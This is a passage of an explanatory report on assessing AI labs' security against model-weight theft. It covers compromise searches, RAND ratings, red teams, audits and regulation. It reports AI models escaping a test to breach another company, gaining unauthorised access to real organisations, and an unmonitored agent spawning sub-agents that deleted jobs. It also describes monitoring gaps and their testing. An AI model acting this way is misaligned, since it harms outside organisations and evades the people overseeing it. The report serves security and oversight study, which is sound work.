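The second search came after OpenAI's models escaped from a test in July 2026 and breached the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Anthropic then went through the records of its own cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations, which it reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the models could go online because a test environment run by another company was wrongly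 configured. The evidence was already in Anthropic's records before the search, much as Kaspersky's clients often had warnings that nobody had followed up.

In another case the blog post describes, an Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. No automatic monitoring covered the employee's use of AI or the agent's activity. The agent started several other agents, one of which deleted a large number of jobs running on those computers. Staff discovered the problem because the jobs were missing. Anthropic believes the deletion was a mistake but has no monitoring record to confirm it. If the agent had copied files instead, there would have been no missing jobs to alert staff.

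Outsiders would need to know about gaps like this one to judge a lab's compromise assessment. Publishing every gap could help a thief, but a lab could show the full list to a government or an auditor and publish the verdict with a general description of its limits.

### The reviews reported in December 2026

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to state hackers. Two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that both companies were at or just below SL3 on RAND's scale (Faisal, 2026). Reuters could not independently verify the report.

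Brianna Rosen, a former official at the White House National Security Council who has studied both companies' security, told the Financial Times that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the labs could do much more and should be required to.

Anthropic replied that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is a serious objection to a rating as precise as "at or just below" a level. An outside reviewer may rate a company too low because they miss defences it keeps secret, or too high because they accept its description of a measure that doesn't work.

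The objection weakens the broader finding much less, since Anthropic says in its own risk report that its defences could not stop the most capable states. But the reviewers may have relied on what Anthropic had published about its defences. If so, the review and the report are partly the same evidence, and their agreement should add little confidence. OpenAI's rating has less support because it relies on the newspaper's sources and Rosen, without a published admission like Anthropic's.

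*OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports Rosen's view that, to close the gap, the labs would need to isolate systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and let fewer employees see sensitive information. These measures could slow the development of new models. Rosen also wants the US government to share specialist expertise and classified threat assessments, which could help the labs decide what a realistic test attacker should be able to do.

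### Why a review is different evidence from an attack

Reviewers assess the defences an organisation has, or says it has, while attackers test whether those defences work. A review alone can show that a lab is below SL3 if the lab lacks something the benchmark requires, but it can't show that a lab with every required measure would stop a crime syndicate.

Reviews can cover attack routes that testers may not stage. For example, a reviewer can assess the risk of bribery by asking how suppliers vet 50,000 contractors. Reviews are also cheaper than tests, so a lab can repeat them whenever its systems change.

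The value of a review depends heavily on what the reviewers may see and who controls publication. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is unusually clear about both. The review, by METR, covers the risk that Anthropic's models might act against people's wishes, not network security. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They expect different terms in future, after an Anthropic announcement that described greater access for independent evaluators.

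Even an unused veto matters to anyone who relies on published reviews as a whole. Suppose a company receives five favourable reviews and five critical ones, and blocks four of the critical ones. The public sees five favourable reviews and one critical one, and all six may be honest.

Anthropic also had an instance of its own Mythos 5 model review a draft risk report. It gave the model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented or left out what the company knew. After a 24-minute review, the model wrote that the section it examined was largely faithful but more reassuring than the full record justified. It also objected that Anthropic had redacted an informative incident entirely. Anthropic accepted the criticisms as fair. The model could compare the draft with the company's private records, which an outside reviewer limited to the draft could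 not have done. But the model was not independent of Anthropic, so outsiders have to trust both the model and the company that trained it.

| Evidence | Who produced it | What they could examine | What the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged attacks on OpenAI | SpecterOps, hired by OpenAI | Corporate, cloud and production systems | That the attacks take place |
| Break-in at OpenAI | Three researchers from Hacktron | OpenAI's systems, as part of a bug-hunting programme | That they got in |
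| Staged attack on Anthropic's monitoring | One METR employee | The monitoring of Anthropic's models, for three weeks | That it had several weaknesses, some since fixed |
| Reviews of weight security | RAND, according to Anthropic | No internal systems, according to Anthropic | A reported rating at or just below SL3 |
| Review of misalignment risk | METR | Anthropic's internal risk report | The whole review |
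| Review of the draft risk report | Anthropic's Mythos 5 model | Internal messages, documents and code | Its main criticisms |

The most useful test would be an attack on the protection of the weights by an independent team with inside knowledge. Even a short public account of such an attack would help. The Bank of England's anonymous summaries show which weaknesses its testers exploit without exposing any one bank, though keeping a lab anonymous would be difficult because there are so few.

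### The other developers

The December ratings cover only OpenAI and Anthropic, so they don't show whether Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft or xAI is better protected. Anthropic's statement that no frontier developer could stop the most capable attackers applies to all of them, but it is a competitor's judgement and makes Anthropic's own shortfall look more normal. The statement is consistent with RAND's 2024 conclusion that nobody could yet reach SL5. The Next Web wrote in August 2026 that no rival had published anything comparable to Anthropic's account of its own failures.

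Counting published incidents is a poor way to compare labs, because a lab that publishes its failures can look less secure than one that doesn't. Most of the incidents described here come from Anthropic's own disclosures, and a company that had searched less thoroughly, or kept its findings private, would have a shorter list. Similarly, reported dwell times can rise because defenders are finding more intruders.

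According to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on Financial Times reporting, Meta's Superintelligence Lab occupies a building that other employees cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. OpenAI has installed turnstiles and screened off parts of its offices, and Anthropic has recruited people from the US intelligence services to watch for dishonest staff. These are sensible precautions against spies, but the Pentagon's testers found ways to reach computer networks at several military sites that also had guards and gates. A staged entry could establish whether a stranger could get past OpenAI's turnstiles.

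### No confirmed theft

The International AI Safety Report, an assessment of AI risks by a large international group of experts, stated that nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND counted leaks of Meta's and Mistral's models, but these may not contradict the report, depending on whether passing on a copy counts as theft. A year later, the Financial Times still treated the theft of a leading model as a danger rather than a known event.

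A theft becomes publicly confirmed only if the lab notices it, somebody discloses it, and the lab or a government confirms it. Each step can fail, and a lab has reason to keep quiet about a loss that would alarm its customers and investors. A government that knew about a theft might also keep quiet to protect its sources.

Suppose, with invented figures, that each of six labs has a 20 per cent chance of a theft in any year. Over three years, there would be between three and four thefts on average. If only one theft in twenty became public, the chance of seeing no confirmed case would still be 83 per cent. If half became public, it would be 15 per cent. Most state espionage probably stays secret, so the lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that thefts are rare.

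There is also evidence that people are trying to breach AI labs' security. Before its stock market listing in November 2026, Anthropic told investors that people using false identities had applied for jobs there and that it expected more to do so. Anthropic could report only the false applicants it had recognised, so there may have been others. It also warned that states and competitors might pressure its employees. Constantin lists a bug in an OpenAI meeting room among the cases that have drawn Silicon Valley's attention to state espionage.

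## How well could a red team test the protection of model weights?

A lab could pay an independent team to try to copy its model weights, and give the team inside knowledge to save time. Such a test could probably show whether the lab's defences would stop criminals and some state hackers. It would show much less about the most capable states, because nobody can hire a team as strong as theirs and because testers can't realistically try some routes a state could use.

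### Which attackers a hired team can imitate

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) find in *AI Security Priorities* that a lab can generally hire a red team to simulate persistent non-state attackers (OC3 in RAND's classes of attacker) and some leading state institutions (OC4), though often at a high price. They write that no commercial service can fully simulate the best-resourced states (OC5).

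The resources behind each class make this judgement plausible. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a policy report on preventing secret changes to AI models, give these rough figures:

| Attacker | People | Budget for one operation | Can a lab hire a team to simulate it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC3 | About 10 | Up to $1 million | Generally |
| OC4 | About 100, for about a year | Up to $10 million | In some cases |
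| OC5 | Up to 1,000, for several years | Up to about $1 billion | Not fully |

A leading lab could afford an OC4 budget of $10 million, which is about an eighth of RAND's figure for the cost of training GPT-4. But RAND notes that a state pays much less for each operation than it would if it started from scratch, because it has already built or bought the tools. A red team with $10 million and no such tools would therefore be weaker than a state operation with the same budget. Giving the team privileges, such as an employee's account, could make up part of the difference.

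Gekker and colleagues warn that a weak test could give a lab a false sense of security. Organisations often give testers too few resources, restrict what they may do, or have no way to enforce repairs. The Pentagon's red teams had too few resources and were restricted in what they could do, and at least two of its weapons programmes had no way to enforce repairs.

### What a specification would settle in advance

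To prevent this, Gekker and colleagues want a common specification for tests against each class from OC3 to OC5. It would cover:

- **Skills:** the size of the team and the depth of its expertise, in both ordinary security and AI systems.
- **Budget:** how many person-years of elite work the lab must pay for, and how much money the team can spend on operations.
- **Permissions:** whether the team may run malicious code, deceive staff and test physical security.
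- **Starting access:** at OC5, employees' login details, network access that stands for a zero-day, entry to buildings and full knowledge of the system's design.
- **Repair deadlines:** for example, two weeks for urgent flaws and four weeks for other serious ones.
- **Retests:** a check that each repair works, and criteria for deciding when the lab needs to redesign a system instead of patching it.

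The specification would also cover weaknesses that the team noticed but could not exploit, and when to keep the test secret from the lab's security staff.

Outsiders need most of these details to interpret a clean result. If a lab says only that a red team failed to reach the weights, readers can't tell whether the team had six months or 41 hours, as one team that tested an American weapon did. With a published specification, readers would at least know the minimum requirements for the test.

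The suggested deadlines are debatable. Two weeks is a long time to leave an urgent flaw open, since attackers may learn of it. But quick fixes can leave the underlying problem in place, as bank regulators found. A lab could block the immediate attack path within days and take longer to fix the underlying cause, provided somebody retests both fixes.

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), another RAND study, compared the 126 measures in RAND's benchmarks for SL2 to SL4 with five widely used sets of security guidance. It lists attempts to extract the weights, by people or by software, among the most critical measures that lack an explicit standard. Ongoing compromise assessment of every device with access also lacks one. A lab could therefore follow all five sets of guidance without ever testing its security by trying to extract the weights.

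Writing the missing standard involves a compromise. Gekker and colleagues expect some labs to reject requirements that are too rigid, while vague requirements would let a lab underfund the test and still claim to comply.

### A proposal from people who sell such tests

*AI Security Priorities* has three authors who work for Irregular, a company that sells red teaming and security assessments to AI labs and governments. Two of them are founders who own part of the company. The paper discloses that the red teaming specification could expand Irregular's market, and that Irregular researchers helped design the interviews and workshop behind the paper's rankings.

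RAND, which employs several of the other authors, sent the paper to independent reviewers with no financial interest in the outcome. It told them about the conflict of interest before they started. It asked them whether the method could have favoured the authors with a conflict, and whether the evidence supported the recommendations.

This is a sensible way to handle the problem, though readers still have to rely on RAND's account of the review. Irregular's interest also affects some claims more than others. As a seller of red teaming, it gains little by admitting that no commercial service can fully simulate OC5, but it could gain a lot from a rule requiring labs to buy longer and more expensive tests.

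The experts ranked the proposal second for cost-effectiveness, which accounts for the effort required and how much others are already doing, but it was not in their top ten for importance.

The paper also provides little independent support for RAND's 2024 recommendations. Sella Nevo of RAND was a senior author of both, and one of Irregular's founders co-wrote the 2024 report when the company was called Pattern Labs.

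### Which defences an attack would reach

RAND sorts 38 ways of stealing model weights into nine categories. The table applies the limits on what testers can do to each category.

| RAND's category | What a staged attack can test | What it would barely reach |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Whether known flaws let the team in | Flaws that only a state knows |
| Compromising existing credentials | Whether testers can obtain staff passwords | Little |
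| Undermining the access control system | Flaws in the software that checks who is signing in | Back doors hidden in a product the lab has bought |
| Bypassing the main security system | Faulty settings and poorly protected extra copies of the weights | Little |
| AI-specific attacks | Known ways of misusing access to the model | Methods that researchers have yet to discover |
| Unusual access to data or networks | Some eavesdropping, with specialist equipment | What a state could collect over years |
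| Physical access | Entry to offices and computer rooms | An armed break-in |
| Supply chain | What an attacker could do with a supplier's access | Hardware altered in a factory, and the supplier's own systems |
| Human intelligence | What a dishonest employee could take | Bribery, extortion and recruits who wait for years |

Access controls and monitoring are the easiest defences to test. RAND's SL3 benchmark, for example, allows only 20 people to make copies of the weights and requires several people to approve each copy. A red team with an ordinary employee's account can find out whether the lab's systems enforce these rules and whether anyone notices an attempt to break them.

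Hardware is much harder to test, because an attack on the lab's network would probably not reveal an altered chip. The lab would need specialists to examine the equipment, perhaps destroying some of it.

Long-term insiders are also hard for a red team to simulate, because a tester who uses an employee's account for three months doesn't have the trust that an employee earns over five years. RAND's SL4 benchmark includes occasional tests of employees' integrity, which might show how some people respond to temptation but not how they would respond to a threat against their families.

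Cloud providers, which rent out computing power, pose the same problem as other suppliers. A lab can let testers attack the systems it controls inside a provider's data centre, but the provider would have to agree to an attack on its own systems. It might reasonably refuse, because the test could put its other customers at risk.

Good defences in one category do not make up for poor ones in another, because a thief needs only one route. If each of the nine categories had an independent 10 per cent chance of containing an open path to the weights, the chance that at least one did would be 61 per cent. If a perfect test showed that four categories were safe, the chance would still be 41 per cent. RAND also judged that eight of the 38 methods were probably feasible for states but not for weaker attackers, so a test that imitated a criminal gang would leave those eight out.

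Testers can also miss a route to the weights by attacking the wrong part of the company. RAND lists five settings in which weights need protection: training, research, the lab's internal use of the model, the public service, and copies that other organisations run on their own computers. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an accurate assessment of one system can still mislead people about the company as a whole. Their example is a lab with a well-defended public service and exposed training systems.

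The lab and the testers also need to agree on what counts as a theft. RAND warns that a thief might need only part of the file, or a compressed version of it, and advises labs to assume that the useful part is at most a tenth of the full size. In the earlier example of a two-terabyte model, copying the whole file while staying below the alarm limit took about eighteen days, so copying a tenth would take less than two. A lab that counted only a complete copy as a theft would overestimate how much time its defenders had.

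### Risks the test itself creates

A red team that can test the protection of the weights may also be able to steal them. If a lab followed RAND's limit of 20 people able to copy the weights and then gave a ten-person red team the same ability, the number of people who could steal them would rise by half. Using a new team each year would bring in different methods, but after five years 50 outsiders would have been able to copy the weights.

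The team's report is also dangerous because, until the lab finishes its repairs, it lists working ways to reach the weights. A foreign intelligence service might find it easier to break into the testing company than into the lab. Testing companies with several AI labs as clients would be especially attractive targets.

Banks and other companies manage similar risks when they share secrets with outsiders. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on the lab's premises or on devices that the lab monitors, and that different auditors see different parts of the company. The same precautions would help with red teams, but they would make testing less realistic. If the lab monitors the testers' devices, its defenders must not have access to that monitoring, or the test won't show whether the defenders would notice a thief.

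An attack could also damage the lab's work. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that teams who try to tamper with a model's training use a replica, because an attack on a real training run could waste millions of dollars, though they admit that this makes the test less realistic. A replica is even less suitable for testing theft, because it may not reproduce the mistakes that make theft possible, such as a forgotten copy of the weights or a password left in a shared folder.

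These risks are a reason to limit the team's access and destroy its notes promptly, but only a weak reason to avoid testing, because the flaws exist even if nobody records them.

### Who should run the tests

A lab can use its own staff, hire a company or invite a government team. Each has different strengths:

| Tester | Main strengths | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| The lab's own team | Knows the systems and can test all year | May share the defenders' blind spots, and outsiders have little reason to trust it |
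| A hired company | Brings experience from other clients | Usually works for two or three months, within limits set by a client who pays |
| A government team | Can use secret intelligence and run longer campaigns | Has too few staff, and labs may not want to let it in |

Government teams' biggest advantage is knowledge of real attackers. Mitch and colleagues write that some Pentagon red teams use classified reports from intelligence agencies to imitate particular states. This reduces the usual weakness of adversary emulation, which is that it can copy only known attacks. The agencies know about many attacks that never became public, though not all of them. Government teams have also tested isolated networks that hold classified information, which resemble the way RAND wants labs to store their most valuable weights.

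Banerjee and Aarne cite Eligible Receiver 97, a secret 1997 exercise in which an NSA team simulated attacks on American military networks and critical infrastructure. It exposed serious weaknesses and helped lead to the creation of US Cyber Command. The team used only publicly available tools, so the exercise does not show how much secret intelligence adds to a red team's abilities.

Staffing is the most immediate obstacle. The Pentagon's red teams already can't meet demand, and Mitch and colleagues report that CISA lost red team staff in early 2025. If the same few people also had to test AI labs, they would have less time to test weapons and federal agencies.

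Labs also have reasons to refuse. They may worry about trade secrets, customers' privacy, interruptions to their work, and a bad result leading to more regulation. If an intelligence agency ran the test and found a zero-day in widely used software, it might prefer to keep the zero-day for its own operations, which would leave the lab exposed.

Mitch and colleagues suggest starting with a "purple team" exercise, in which attackers and defenders work together openly. This would build trust and help the lab fix problems quickly. But it would be poor evidence of whether the defenders could detect an intruder, because they would know what the attackers were doing.

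Banerjee and Aarne also propose a gradual start. One or two labs would volunteer in the first year and two or three more in the second. In the third year, tests could become compulsory for labs with large federal contracts or labs that the government considers critical infrastructure. Intelligence agencies would attack the labs' networks, while private specialists would try to tamper with the models. Banerjee and Aarne are mainly concerned with tampering rather than theft, but an intruder would need to get through many of the same defences to do either.

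They want the government to classify the results so that real attackers can't use them, and to share anonymized lessons among the labs. Secrecy would protect the labs, but the public would have to trust an unpublished verdict. Classified results could also leak, and RAND notes that American intelligence agencies have themselves suffered severe breaches. A public statement of the class of attacker simulated, the length of the test and whether the team reached the weights would reveal much less than the full report.

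A hired team is probably adequate for OC3 if someone other than the lab checks the team's budget and permissions. For OC4 and above, a government team would add knowledge that is hard to buy. The lab's own team can test between these exercises.

### What an audit could add

An audit would cost less than an OC4 exercise, though the cost estimates are rough, and it could cover routes that testers may not attack. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence readers can place in an audit of an AI company.

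| Level | Length | Estimated cost | What auditors could find | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Usually a few weeks | $300,000 to $600,000 | Glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice |
| AAL-2 | Months | $1 million or more | Carelessness and basic failures of security | Problems in areas they did not sample |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment | Very sophisticated deception |
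| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, even on a small scale | Completely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. In January 2026, they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible.

Audits at the lower levels, AAL-1 and AAL-2, would provide little evidence of whether a skilled thief could copy the weights. At AAL-1, auditors accept most of what the company tells them without checking it. At AAL-2, they gather more of their own evidence, including interviews with security staff, but can still miss anything outside their sample. Their attacks at both levels mainly test how the AI system behaves.

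An audit would be more useful if combined with a staged attack. Auditors could confirm that the red team had the skills and access the lab claimed, that the lab did not quietly remove weak systems from the scope, and that it finished its repairs.

Who pays matters for audits as well as staged attacks. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, and at AAL-3 they want someone other than the lab to fund the audit. They also want auditors to draw a negative conclusion if a lab refuses access without a good reason. Some of these authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in the subject too.

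### What the rules require

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to requiring red teaming than any American commitment does. Companies sign it voluntarily to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models agree to state which attackers their security should stop, including outside non-state attackers and insiders. The code lists red teaming as one way to check that the defences work. But it does not set the team's size, budget or starting access, or specifically require the team to try to copy the weights. The EU's AI Office would have to decide whether a short test by a weak team was enough.

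Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. None of the announced deadlines is for a staged attack, so a company could apparently meet them with auditors who only read documents and interview staff. The minimum standards for internal controls, due by 31 January 2027, could still include a staged attack.

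Mitch and colleagues describe a possible stricter American system, in which Congress would pass a law covering developers of high-risk models. Developers that used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model would face penetration tests by government teams. A developer might have 30 days to repair a critical failure, and could face fines or a temporary halt to training if it did not. Mitch and colleagues also outline two milder systems, one for companies that sell to the government and one run by the industry. Both rely on audits and automated scans for known flaws, and neither requires staged attacks.

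They expect the strict version to provide the most security and burden companies the most. A less burdensome rule might require each lab to publish the specification and date of its last staged attack. This would make a poor test harder to hide, though it wouldn't force a lab to run a good one.

### Testing that never stops

A staged attack tests a lab's defences only as they are at the time, and labs change their systems constantly. Gekker and colleagues suggest that continuous or nearly continuous testing may be more valuable than occasional exercises. They draw partly on the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's practice of stationing at least two full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant.

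AI agents could make continuous testing much cheaper. Meserole (2026) told Congress in *The AI Security Landscape* that AI systems can act as "friendly attackers" which find flaws before criminals do. Meserole heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI writes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its strongest models continually test the containment of its training systems. Containment keeps a model from escaping, so these tests do not directly show whether a thief could break in.

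The benefit could still be large. In the earlier example of a company that updates its software every week, the chance of at least one new path to its most valuable asset within three years was 79 per cent. If an agent tested every update and found four out of every five new paths, and the company closed them immediately, the chance that any remained would fall to 27 per cent.

Agents would find fewer of the flaws outside their abilities, however often they searched. ARTEMIS, for example, handled graphical interfaces badly. Running several agents might help less than it seems. Gekker and colleagues warn that agents that approve each other's actions are likely to share blind spots if they learned from similar data, and agents that look for flaws probably do too.

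Continuous testing could also make it harder to notice a real intruder. The traces of authorised tests sometimes confused Kaspersky's analysts, and a lab that tested constantly would always have such traces. Defenders might learn to recognise the agents and miss attackers who behave differently, as the federal agency's staff did with their in-house red teams. Or they might start ignoring alarms that usually turn out to be tests.

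An agent that can break into a lab's systems is itself dangerous. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and breached another company, so a lab would need to strictly limit what its testing agents could reach. If those limits kept the agents away from the weights, human testers would have to test the last layer of defence.

People would also have to test most of the physical and personnel security. An agent can check every update overnight, but it can't walk past a guard, inspect a delivery of chips or judge whether a trusted colleague has started to behave strangely. If agents took over the routine searches, a lab's human testers could spend more time on this work.
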